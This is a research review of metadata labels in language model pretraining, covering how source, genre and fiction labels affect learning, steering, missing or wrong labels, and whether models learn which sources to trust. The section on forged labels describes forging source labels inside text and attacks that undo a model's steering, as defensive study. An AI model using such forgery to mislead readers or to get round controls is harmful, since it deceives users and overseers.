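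A lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned more about a subject. Adding only the path from a page's URL lowered the loss almost as fast as adding the full URL, because the path often summarises the page and the model can copy words from it. For example, a model that sees "wiki/Metadata" can easily predict the word "metadata" in the article below without necessarily learning anything about metadata.

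Adding more labels did not produce larger gains. A model trained with both the address and the three-grade quality label scored 46.1%, lower than one trained with no labels. Combining the address with the two-digit quality score sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared by the end. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of labels for questions whose answers depend on the country, also found that web addresses alone worked better than addresses combined with place labels. Of its 15.6 million addresses, 42.7% already contained a country code, so a separate country label often repeated information in the address. This repetition explains why an extra label might not help, but it doesn't explain why one might make results worse.

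Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi ran MeCo's two-stage schedule on their own data and found no gain. The resulting model scored 46.7%, the same as the standard model. This disagreement with MeCo's results remains unexplained, though the three researchers suggest that the different datasets, models and testing software might be responsible. MeCo's main runs also used a peak learning rate ten times that of the later study.

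FineWeb-Edu's narrow focus on educational pages might also leave fewer differences for labels to mark. Gao and colleagues' results support this idea only weakly, since their gain was 1.1 points on C4, 0.8 on RefinedWeb and 1.0 on DCLM, the most heavily filtered of the three. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to predict how much MeCo would help on a new corpus.

### A label for fiction

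Most of these experiments labelled sites, subjects or quality, but *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) included a content label with separate values for fictional and nonfictional narrative. A small language model read each document and its web address, then assigned this label along with one for the source (academic, media, personal and so on) and one for how long the information stays valid. A reference article might begin "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen".

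Li and colleagues trained the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens. Its average score on ten tests had been 52.4%. It fell to 51.6% when the added text was unlabelled and rose to 53.5% when the text carried the three labels.

They then ran an ablation, removing one label at a time. Removing the content label, which distinguished fiction from nonfiction, lowered the average by 0.02 points. Removing the source label lowered it by 0.05, and removing the stability label lowered it by 0.16. Any two of the labels were evidently nearly as effective as all three. None of the ten tests measured whether the model could separate events in novels from events in the world, so a fiction label could have reduced that confusion without affecting the average.

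### Calling up a source

Users can also add a label to the prompt of a model trained with labels. Gao and colleagues call this conditional inference, and it still worked after the cooldown. With no worked examples, their MeCo model correctly answered 54.7% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Adding the web address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised this to 60.9%. Adding the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%.

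The model scored 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's label than with the 4chan label. It may have learned to treat the trivia site as more reliable, but that site is also full of short questions with short answers, so its label may have improved only how the model answered. The 4chan label lowered the score by only 1.1 points compared with using no label, and neither label changed what the model had stored.

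The addresses didn't have to be real. The researchers invented one for most of the ten tests, such as "www.factquizmaster.com", and didn't tune them by trial and error. Using the addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the standard model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. On TruthfulQA, though, the invented "www.factcheckfun.com" raised the standard model's score by 1.9 points and MeCo's by 1.6, so a suggestive address can evidently help even a model that never trained with address labels.

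Li and colleagues found a larger effect on TruthfulQA with their own labels. Their model scored 36.6% without a label and 40.4% with one chosen to suit the test, though this gain depends on someone choosing a suitable label before asking the question. In the same comparison, MeCo went from 36.3% to 36.1% with its invented address. Adding a label at test time doesn't change a model's parameters, so Li's model improved by favouring different answers rather than by gaining new knowledge.

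Labels can also make a model's writing less offensive. Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 passages with no prompt and another 4,096 after the label "en.wikipedia.org", then scored them with Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity. The label lowered average toxicity for both models, and more for MeCo. With the label, MeCo was several times less likely to produce toxic text than the standard model was without it.

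A label that marks text as coming from Wikipedia is an indirect label for politeness. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) labelled toxicity directly. It used a classifier to rate each sample of training text, then added the rating to the sample as a number or a plain-language instruction.

### Turning the label up

The effect of a label can be made stronger than it was in training. Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi computed these scores with and without the label, then exaggerated the difference:

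$$s_\gamma(w) = s(w \mid \text{no label}) + \gamma\,\big[s(w \mid \text{label}) - s(w \mid \text{no label})\big]$$

Here $s(w)$ is the score of token $w$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the label. When $\gamma$ is 0 the label has no effect, and when it is 1 the label has its normal effect. As an invented example, suppose a token has a probability of 1% without the label and 4% with it, and the label lowers the probability of every other token by the same factor. Setting $\gamma$ to 2 raises the token's probability to about 15%, and setting it to 4 raises it to about 75%.

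The researchers steered their models at a strength of 1.5 and asked GPT-4o to rate how well they continued 50 prompts about health. Steering raised the average rating from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10 for the model trained with topic and format labels, but left the standard model at about 7.7. So these labels helped with steering even though they hadn't sped up learning. However, the standard model did better than the labelled one on history prompts with a quality label. GPT-4o's ratings combined accuracy with coherence and relevance.

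Some continuations show that steering has little to do with truth. The researchers steered the model with labels for the topic "Fashion & Beauty" and the format "Personal Blog" on the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At a strength of 2 the model continued "of his taste in makeup", and at 4 it gave too much jewellery as the reason, both of which a reader would recognise as absurd.

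Labels from reputable sites produced errors that are easier to miss. Given the web address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the model placed the discoveries of insulin and X-rays in Paris, rather than in Toronto and Würzburg respectively. Given the address of *The New York Times*, it described Paris as the largest city in Europe.

When ordinary labels are used to control a model, later text can outweigh them because they sit in the same stream of text as everything else. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its labels through a separate component. The part of the model that generates text can read from this component but can't change it. The labels are 844 features of meaning, which users can ask for or rule out. When nobody supplies labels, the model predicts its own.

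During training, the researchers also spliced together pieces of different documents. This made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, so the model had to rely more on the labels. Mancelle-3B could be steered about as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size trained on more than twenty times as much text, and was much more resistant to hostile prompts.

### Labels in a production model

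The experiments so far used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Few public accounts describe source and genre labels in full-scale commercial models. One clear example is *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun. The model has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. Its pretraining covered about 17.6 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as MeCo's main run.

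StepFun put a readable line of labels in front of each training example. The line gave the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the domain and the source. The company cited earlier research on metadata as its reason, and expected the labels to make the text after them easier to predict.

For the first 3.8 trillion tokens or so, the model learned to predict the labels as well as the text. With *c* for the labels and *x* for the text, its loss had two parts:

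$$-\log p(c, x) = -\log p(c) - \log p(x \mid c)$$

The first part trains the model to predict which labels are likely, and the second trains it to use them to predict the text. After this period StepFun dropped the first part, leaving the same loss as MeCo's. The company reasoned that the model had learned to use the labels by then, so training could focus on the text. Gao and colleagues had left label tokens out of the loss from the start because including them slightly hurt their results, but neither team published a comparison of the two schedules at StepFun's scale. StepFun also doesn't mention a cooldown without labels when describing them.

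Before any training as an assistant, Step 3.5 Flash correctly answered 31.6% of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and beat a DeepSeek model with about three times as many parameters. StepFun ran ablations on network design and training data selection, but none compared training with and without labels, so we can't tell from the model's scores whether the labels helped, made no difference or slightly hurt performance.

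## What happens when labels are missing, wrong or forged?

People using a model like Step 3.5 Flash don't normally type a line giving the source and content type before their question, so a model trained with labels has to work without them most of the time. Labels can also disappear before training starts. Developers convert documents into tokens and pack them into large binary files, which erases the identity of each record, according to *OriginBlame* (2026). Unless someone keeps a separate index, nobody can tell afterwards which tokens came from which source.

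### An artificial language with 32 sources

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* provides the most controlled evidence on missing labels, using training text generated entirely from context-free grammars. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a string of other symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. Generation starts with a single symbol, S, and applies the rules until only final symbols are left.

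This invented example has two steps, each with two alternative rule sets. In the first step, rule set 1 turns S into A B, and rule set 2 turns it into B A. In the second, rule set 1 turns A into 00 and B into 01, and rule set 2 turns A into 11 and B into 011.

| Rule set, first step | Rule set, second step | After the first step | Final sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A B | 0001 |
| 1 | 2 | A B | 11011 |
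| 2 | 1 | B A | 0100 |
| 2 | 2 | B A | 01111 |

Each pair of choices works like a source with its own way of writing, and a label naming both choices identifies that source. Without the label, a reader who has seen only "0" can rule out just one of the four sources. Seeing "01" leaves two possible sources, and seeing "00" leaves one.

The real grammars had five steps with a choice of two rule sets at each, which gives 32 sources. Each step replaced every symbol with two or three others, so the finished sequences were between 32 and 243 symbols long. Some replacements were random, so one source could produce many different sequences.

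The researchers trained one kind of model without labels and three kinds with labels that revealed the first choice, the first three or all five. The labelled models saw the labels on a random half of their training sequences and blank placeholders on the other half. In the main test, each model received the opening of a sequence, without a label, and wrote the rest. The result counted as correct if the rules could have produced the whole sequence.

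| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

*Correct completions without labels, in per cent, from the grammar study.*

Given five symbols, the model trained with full labels never wrote a correct sequence, while the unlabelled model did so four times in five. At 25 symbols, all three labelled models scored higher than the unlabelled one, but the gains were much smaller than the losses. The largest gain was 6.8 points, and most of these scores have an uncertainty of two to four points. Full labels brought no clear gain at any length.

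The researchers explain this with the weighted average over sources described earlier in this report. When a label gives the source, the model can concentrate on learning what text from each source looks like, which is the easier task. It gets less practice at identifying the source from the text, because only the unlabelled half of the data requires that. A long prompt makes the source obvious, so the model can use what it learned, but it guesses poorly from a short one. Probes support this explanation. After five symbols, probes on the models trained with three or five labels identified the source no better than chance, and the gap between them and the model trained without labels had mostly closed by 50 or 100 symbols.

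One result doesn't fit so well. On unlabelled text, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well, with losses that differed by at most 0.0005 at the five positions the researchers checked. Calibration was also about the same. The researchers suggest that better knowledge of each source cancels out worse guesses about which source the text came from. But it would be quite a coincidence if the two cancelled so exactly at every position, especially near the start, where the guesses should be worst. Perhaps the models had the information in a form that simple probes miss, and went wrong mainly when writing long sequences, where a single bad symbol ruins the result. Whatever the cause, a developer who tracked only the loss would not have noticed a problem.

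The same pattern appears in real text, but it is much weaker. When Fan and colleagues tested their first set of models without labels or worked examples, the model trained with quality grades scored 45.8% and the one trained with topics and formats scored 46.3%, both below the standard model's 46.7%. With five examples, neither was more than 0.1 points behind. The drops were small presumably because even a short English question contains more clues than five symbols of an artificial language.

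Mixing in unlabelled text isn't a complete remedy, since half the data in the grammar study was unlabelled. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* instead uses a cooldown at the end of training, which the grammar study didn't try.

### Labels in training, in use, in both or in neither

*MAPLE*, the study of questions whose answers depend on the country, separates the effect of labels in training from their effect at the time of use. Its models were trained on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. Half of the main models were trained with each article's web address, country and continent placed before the text, and the other half with the article alone.

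To test them, the researchers wrote 1,700 questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", each paired with two countries that have different correct answers. A model "switches" on a question if, for each country, it prefers that country's answer to the other's. The researchers also measured perplexity on held-out news articles, counting only the articles' own words. The perplexities below come from an extra pair of models with a slightly different design, which they trained as a check.

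| Labels in training | Labels in use | Perplexity, 1 billion parameters | Switching, 1 billion | Switching, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 10.45 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 9.85 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33 | 7.8 | 24.1 |

*Switching in per cent of question pairs; lower perplexity is better. From *MAPLE*.*

The zeros are built into the test, because a model that isn't told the country gets the same prompt twice and has to give the same answer. The zeros confirm that the questions don't reveal the country, but they can't show what a model learned from its labels.

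In MAPLE, a model trained with labels had about 6% better perplexity than one trained without them when the labels were present, but about 5% worse when they were removed, so it had come to depend on them. In the grammar study, removing the labels didn't affect the loss, and in MeCo it hardly did. The most likely reason for the difference is that those models had also trained on some unlabelled text, while MAPLE's labelled models apparently had not. The MAPLE result comes from only one pair of models, each trained once.

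A model trained without labels could still use them. Labels slightly lowered its perplexity, and it did most of the answer switching between countries that models trained with labels did, probably because "Country: Japan" is ordinary English. The test prompts also named the country each question was about. Training with labels increased switching by 1.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

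The benefit grows with model size when measured in points, as the researchers conclude, but it shrinks from 29% to 13% as a share of the unlabelled model's score. Only the larger models' prompts included "Answer for Sri Lanka, not a different country", so the prompts may explain part of the difference between sizes.

### Wrong labels

Bad labels will mislead a model that uses labels. In the MAPLE study, the labelled model's accuracy fell steadily as wrong addresses, countries and continents replaced the correct ones in a growing share of questions, while accuracy without labels barely changed.

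Errors in the training labels are harder to avoid, because people don't fully agree about genre. *Babbar26 main × genre* (Bournonville, Levy and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement scores between annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Annotators of CORE, a large English collection, reached 0.66 when choosing among eight main genres and 0.53 among 56 narrower ones. Annotators of GINCO, a Slovene collection, reached 0.71 with 24 categories.

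Clearer rules can make annotators agree much more often. On their own 1,110 pages, Bournonville and colleagues' two sets of annotations agreed 84.5% of the time at first and 97.1% after they added rules for ambiguous cases. But their five genres (article, list, landing page, single item and interactive page) describe layout. A short story and a news report are both continuous blocks of text, so both would be articles. Agreement was therefore high partly because the annotators didn't have to tell fact from fiction.

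Automatic labellers often get the genre wrong. *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score of 79% with 25 genres in 16 languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) used a classifier of this kind to label an entire web corpus. The classifier's F1 score was 66% in languages for which it had no training examples.

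Even a much better classifier would struggle with fiction, because fiction is rare. Suppose that 2% of web pages are fiction, which is close to the share of creative writing that Wettig and colleagues measured. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the fiction and wrongly flags only 2% of everything else. Out of 10,000 pages it labels 180 of the 200 fictional ones correctly, but it also labels 196 of the other 9,800 as fiction:

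$$\frac{180}{180 + 196} \approx 48\%$$

With these invented error rates, more than half the pages labelled "fiction" would be something else. The label would still be informative, since it raises the chance that a page is fiction from 2% to 48%, and the model could also use the page's style to make a better guess.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern are probably worse than random ones. Random errors weaken the link between the label and the text, but if a labeller files every spoof news story under "news", the model is consistently trained to treat spoofs as a kind of news.

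The closest experiment on the effect of such errors is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested removing text rather than labelling it. The researchers used a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical or not, then kept those marked medical out of a model's training. Their best classifier was wrong on 11% of tokens. They randomly flipped some of its decisions to make it less accurate (flipping one in ten raises the error rate to about 19%) and trained new models on the result. Small increases in error made the filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less.

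A wrong label may do less damage than a filter's mistake. When a filter misses a token, the model learns what the filter was meant to keep out, but a model that reads a mislabelled page can still use the page's content to tell what kind of text it is. None of the labelling experiments described so far flipped a known share of ordinary labels, and I'd want to see that test before relying on this idea.

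### One label for a mixed document

One correct label may not be enough for a mixed document, as with the chapter of *War and Peace*. A newspaper review of a historical novel might report the author's age, quote a page of invented dialogue and repeat the publisher's claims about sales, all under the label "review". Fan and colleagues split long documents into several sequences and put the same label in front of each. If that label were "fiction", a novel's historical afterword could end up in a sequence of its own and still be marked as fiction.

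One solution is to give mixed documents their own label. *CLASSLA-web* (2024), a set of web collections in South Slavic languages, uses the label "Mix" when its classifier gives no genre a probability of at least 0.8. Only 3% to 5% of documents in each collection get this label, because a news report full of quotations is still a typical news report. Documents that mix facts with other people's claims are much more common than documents that mix genres, which seem to be fairly rare. The label also doesn't show what kind of text each passage is.

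Bournonville and colleagues allow two labels on one page only if one structure sits inside another, as in a Reddit feed where every item in the list has its own voting and reply buttons. They warn annotators not to add a second label just because they can't decide between two. They also had people mark the main content of each page, leaving out comments and sidebars. Agreement was lowest on articles, where people found it hard to say where the article stops and the surrounding material begins. They agreed on 82.3% of page elements in articles, compared with 94.6% on interactive pages.

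Labelling smaller units would let the label change partway through a document. The token-filtering researchers found that marking single tokens removed as much medical knowledge as discarding whole documents, with less harm to the model's knowledge of biology. They could mark only the words about a disease in a news report. They didn't need token-by-token examples to train the classifier that assigned the labels. It was only slightly worse when they gave every training token the label of its document or sentence.

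That is encouraging, but medical text is easier to identify because it uses distinctive words like "catheter" and "vaccine". Accounts of an invented battle and a real one can use the same vocabulary, so a classifier that finds medical passages inside a mixed document might not find fictional ones.

### Forged labels

Someone can also forge a source label, and how easily depends on where the label comes from. If a classifier assigns labels by style, a writer can imitate the style. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to tell which language model had written a passage about financial risk. It identified the right model for 98.7% of the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a rewrite in another style. Machine-written passages could still be told from human ones almost perfectly after rewriting.

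A web address recorded by the crawler is harder to fake, because it comes from the site the crawler visited. But someone can still post a false story on a respectable site that accepts contributions, in which case the address is correct but misleading.

The simplest way to forge a label is to type it into the text. Anyone can put MeCo's "URL: en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a forum post. Fan and colleagues put special tokens around their labels, and a developer could strip those tokens out of incoming text, but the model still receives the label and the text in one stream.

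Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that this can't be made completely safe. A model converts every token to a list of numbers, and the word "the" gets the same numbers whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose someone has to decide from such numbers whether a passage is trusted or untrusted, and both are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

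$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how much the numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ. It runs from 0, when they are distributed identically, to 1, when they never overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible judge is wrong 5% of the time.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that there is also an overlap in the model's later activations, which reflect the surrounding text as well. Their result is therefore weaker than "impossible" suggests. It also doesn't apply to designs that keep trusted and untrusted material apart by construction.

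Castillo and colleagues' model, Mancelle-3B, receives its labels through a separate channel that the text can't change. A false statement in the text that it comes from Wikipedia therefore doesn't alter its label.

The labels also change within a document. Each covers a segment of roughly 256 tokens, and the model can use only the labels for the segment it is processing. This would suit the mixed documents above, such as a novel whose afterword needs a different label from its chapters.

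To test the design, the researchers steered Mancelle-3B and several ordinary models towards a concept, then added text to the prompt that was meant to undo the steering. When attackers could see only the replies, Mancelle-3B kept around nine tenths of the steering, while two stronger models that had received the concept as an instruction in the prompt kept about a quarter or less. A fairer comparison is with an older model of similar size that had extra training on the same steered conversations. It kept nearly as much as Mancelle-3B when attackers could see only the replies, so some of the robustness may come from that training rather than from the separate channel. When attackers had access to the model's internal calculations, Mancelle-3B kept about four fifths of the steering and the older model kept well under half.

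The researchers also compared a smaller version to an ordinary model of almost the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. The version with the channel again held up far better, which is the best evidence that the channel itself matters. The channel isn't a complete defence, because attackers who could write directly into the inner layers of Mancelle-3B removed most of the steering.

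These tests show that a label can keep its influence when the text works against it, but the labels tested were concepts to write about, not sources or genres. The labels also come only from each segment's own text, so they couldn't expose a well-imitated hoax. And because Mancelle-3B predicts its own labels when nobody supplies them, the text can still influence the channel indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect an attacker would need access to the model's internals to exploit it.

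The method also takes a lot of computing. Labelling enough text to train Mancelle-3B without repeating any would take about half as much computing as the training itself. The team instead repeated a smaller labelled set nearly ten times, and attributes the model's slightly lower scores on general knowledge and coding to the repetition. Sending a crawler's record of the web address through the same channel would take almost no computing, and no page could overwrite the record, but Castillo and colleagues didn't try this.

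## Can a model learn which labels mark text worth believing?

A model has to learn which sites are reliable, because even a web address that can't be forged doesn't show this. Developers could grade the sites themselves, but the training text may already contain the evidence, because claims from a careful site tend to fit with other documents and claims from a careless one often don't. Researchers call it implicit meta-learning when a model learns from this evidence which labels mark useful text, and then absorbs more from new text with those labels. The model has learned something about how to learn, although nobody made that a goal of training.

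### Two meaningless tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, tested for the effect with labels that had no prior meaning. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random five-character aliases and wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. A short "definition" linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, so the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of words like "define" or "Wikipedia".

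The strings in this example are invented:

| Stage | Definition | Question and answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kvuzpa bexol Cleopatra | When was bexol born? 1st century BC |
| 1 | dormif tuqan Socrates | When was tuqan born? 19th century |
| 2 | kvuzpa wimfo Charles Darwin | None |
| 2 | dormif hagle Marie Curie | None |

In the first stage, definitions tagged "kvuzpa" always agree with the questions. The model already knows from pretraining when Cleopatra lived, so learning that bexol is Cleopatra helps it predict the answers about bexol. Definitions tagged "dormif" never agree with the questions. The answers about tuqan fit someone else, so a model that took tuqan to be Socrates would predict them worse. The definitions and questions are separate training examples, so the model has to connect them through its parameters.

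The second stage continued training on definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. Nothing in the training data contradicted either definition, so only the tags indicated that Darwin's was more reliable than Curie's. The researchers then asked the model questions such as what wimfo did and what hagle did.

The model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, answered questions about aliases more accurately when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The gap was small but consistent over 20 runs, each with new strings and a new division of the people. (The researchers show its size only in graphs.) The gap was considerably larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce both about equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering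 questions.

### When the reliable tag is wrong

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often each tag was right. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that agreed with the training questions. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag 5%, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions.

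The vaccine paper in *The Lancet* is a real case where this would do harm. A model that had learned to rely on the journal might absorb the paper's claim more readily than a correct rebuttal on an obscure website. Relying on a source that is right 95% of the time is sensible when there is no other evidence, but the model in the experiment had five questions about each person to check the definition against.

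### Where the effect appears

Larger models showed the effect more reliably. Among the GPT-Neo models, only the larger ones showed it with famous people, and only the largest showed it with a harder set of questions about books, films and other creative works. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters showed it too. T5-3B, which has a different design, showed a clear effect for people in the two-stage experiment but apparently none for creative works.

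The effect appeared even without pretraining, in a very small model that the researchers trained from scratch on aliases for numbers and questions asking whether an alias's number appeared in a list. It was weak in this model but statistically clear over 50 runs. An image-recognition network also showed the effect, with patterns of pixels as tags.

The effect depended heavily on word order. On questions about names, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. This matches the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, the effect disappeared on questions about names and weakened on the others. A source note at the end of a document might therefore have less effect than one at the beginning, though three-word definitions are weak evidence about whole documents.

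### Possible mechanisms

The design rules out several simple explanations. The tags were random strings, so the model had no existing associations with them, and the researchers assigned people to the tags at random. The definitions weren't in the prompt during testing, so the model couldn't have discounted them by reading the tags beside them. When the researchers put definitions in the prompt, the model learned to use those with the reliable tag and ignore the others, but that only requires reading the prompt.

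One remaining explanation is that the model learned in the first stage that "kvuzpa" means something like "is" and "dormif" something like "is not". A model told that hagle is not Marie Curie would be unlikely to answer as if hagle were Marie Curie. The researchers tested this by skipping the first stage and using the words "is" and "is not" as tags. Definitions with "is" did better on questions about names but not on questions about attributes such as country, so meaning alone reproduced only part of the effect. Krasheninnikov's 2024 summary, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, adds that learning a tag's meaning doesn't explain why a model would change how it updates its parameters.

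Another possible explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to identify an alias's tag from the model's activations during a question. The probe failed with the standard word order, even though the effect was present, so the model is probably not using an alias's tag when it answers. The researchers consider it plausible that the model still retrieves only from where it stores reliable definitions.

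The third explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the list of changes to the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Suppose the model takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on a definition $d$. To a first approximation, its loss on a question $q$ becomes

$$L_q(\theta - \eta\, g_d) \approx L_q(\theta) - \eta\,(g_d \cdot g_q)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $g_d$ and $g_q$ are the gradients for the definition and the question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on the definition also improves the answer to the question.

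Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those of the matching questions. By the formula, this alignment is nearly the same as the effect, so the measurement describes what changed inside the model but doesn't explain why.

The researchers suggest that training in small batches may be the cause. A batch is the set of examples the model processes before each update, and earlier work found that small batches favour parameters for which different batches have similar gradients. As this explanation predicts, the effect weakened as batches grew and practically vanished at about 16,000 examples, essentially the whole training set. But the model's accuracy also fell on all kinds of question, so the large batches may just have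 made it learn less. The researchers regard the cause as unresolved.

### Biographies among junk

Labels might also help determine what a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can hold, in bits per parameter. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave details such as each person's date of birth, university and employer. A model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

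They then made seven eighths of the training text "junk", meaning biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Training took eight times as long, so that each useful biography still appeared 100 times, yet the model stored as little as a twentieth of the useful knowledge it had stored without the junk. When they added one special token to the start of every useful biography, it stored half as much as without the junk.

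| Times the model met each useful fact | Loss from junk, no label | Loss from junk, useful text labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not reported |

*Loss of stored useful knowledge compared with 100 exposures and no junk, from Allen-Zhu and Li.*

At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits when trained without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and a token marking the useful text. The model was not told what the token meant. It could learn this only because facts after the token were repeated, while facts elsewhere almost never were.

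"Junk" here refers to how often a biography was repeated, not to whether it was true. The junk biographies were invented in the same way as the useful ones and looked the same, but were repeated less often. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did the model no harm, presumably because there was so little to store. In this experiment, an accurate parish register whose entries each appeared once would count as junk, while a collection of widely repeated myths would count as useful.

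Allen-Zhu and Li predicted that putting domain names in front of ordinary web pages would help similarly. MeCo, the labelling method with a cooldown, later used such labels and gained about one point on ten tests, far from a tenfold recovery. Its setting was much less favourable, because the corpus was already filtered and a real domain contains both useful and useless pages. Fan and colleagues also point out that real labels can't capture everything that matters about a text, whereas labels in artificial experiments usually record the rules that produced the data. MeCo's success with random strings fits the idea that a model can learn from scratch which labels are useful, but doesn't prove it.

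### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested reliability more directly in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. The training data included both descriptions, each preceded by its source's name. For 40 of the chatbots, it also included unlabelled descriptions, each matching one of the two versions. The researchers defined a source's reliability as the share of these that matched that source's version.

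After finetuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the researchers asked it what the other 20 chatbots do. The finetuning data contained only two conflicting descriptions of each, so the model could favour one only by using what it had learned about the sources.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers matching TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

*Averages over five rounds of finetuning, from Berglund and colleagues.*

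The model learned to prefer the more reliable source even when that source was wrong a quarter of the time, matching it in 92% of answers. The experiment didn't record the model's confidence, so it can't show whether that confidence was calibrated. If a source is right 75% of the time, choosing it every time gives the most correct answers, but a calibrated model should be only 75% confident in each.

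The last row should be close to 50%. The extra ten points could be due to chance, since results varied by about seven points between rounds, or the model may have treated a technology outlet as a better source on chatbots. TechNews was never the less reliable source in these tests, so the source names might have contributed a little to the results in the other rows too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by using random strings instead of names.

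The model also only had to repeat a description. It might have learned that unlabelled text usually copies TechNews, which would help it predict text, without learning which source is right. A stronger test is whether the model acts on the better source's description, for example by replying in German when playing a chatbot that TechNews says speaks German. Berglund and colleagues tried some experiments like this, but the early results were inconclusive.

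### What the labels predicted

These results are early, and the models are now old or small. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the experiments by Krasheninnikov's and Berglund's teams in the same way. In this interpretation, a model sees claims from two sources, then sees text that would make sense if one source were reliable, and infers that this source is reliable. The paper reinterprets the earlier results but doesn't replicate them, and it doesn't show which mechanism inside the model produces the inference.

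In all three experiments, the label predicted something that helped the model lower its training loss. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, the label predicted whether a definition would help with questions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's, it predicted whether a fact would come up again, and in Berglund's, it predicted which version the unlabelled text would repeat. If the rest of the training text is mostly true, a model that learns labels this way will tend to favour accurate sources. If a falsehood is common enough, the model could favour the sources that spread it.

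*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a case where tracking truth lowers the loss. Each training example contains two facts, which are either both correct or both corrupted at random. If a fifth of the examples are corrupted, a model that ignores the first fact can give the second only an 80% chance of being correct. A model that has already learned the first fact can check whether it is stated correctly and, if it is, raise that chance to 100%. This works only because the two statements are true or false together, as neighbouring statements would tend to be if some writers were consistently more honest than others.

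Consistent errors are harder for a model to reject than random ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the probability it divided between correct and wrong answers, compared with 50% by chance. Models of 26 million parameters or fewer did no better than chance. In larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, replacing the random errors with errors that followed a learnable rule lowered the correct answer's share from 5 points above chance to 7 points below.

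These models had no source labels, but the result suggests how such labels could mislead a model. If several hoax sites repeat one coherent story, text from one could make text from the others easier to predict. A model might then learn that their labels mark useful text, just as one learned to rely on "kvuzpa".

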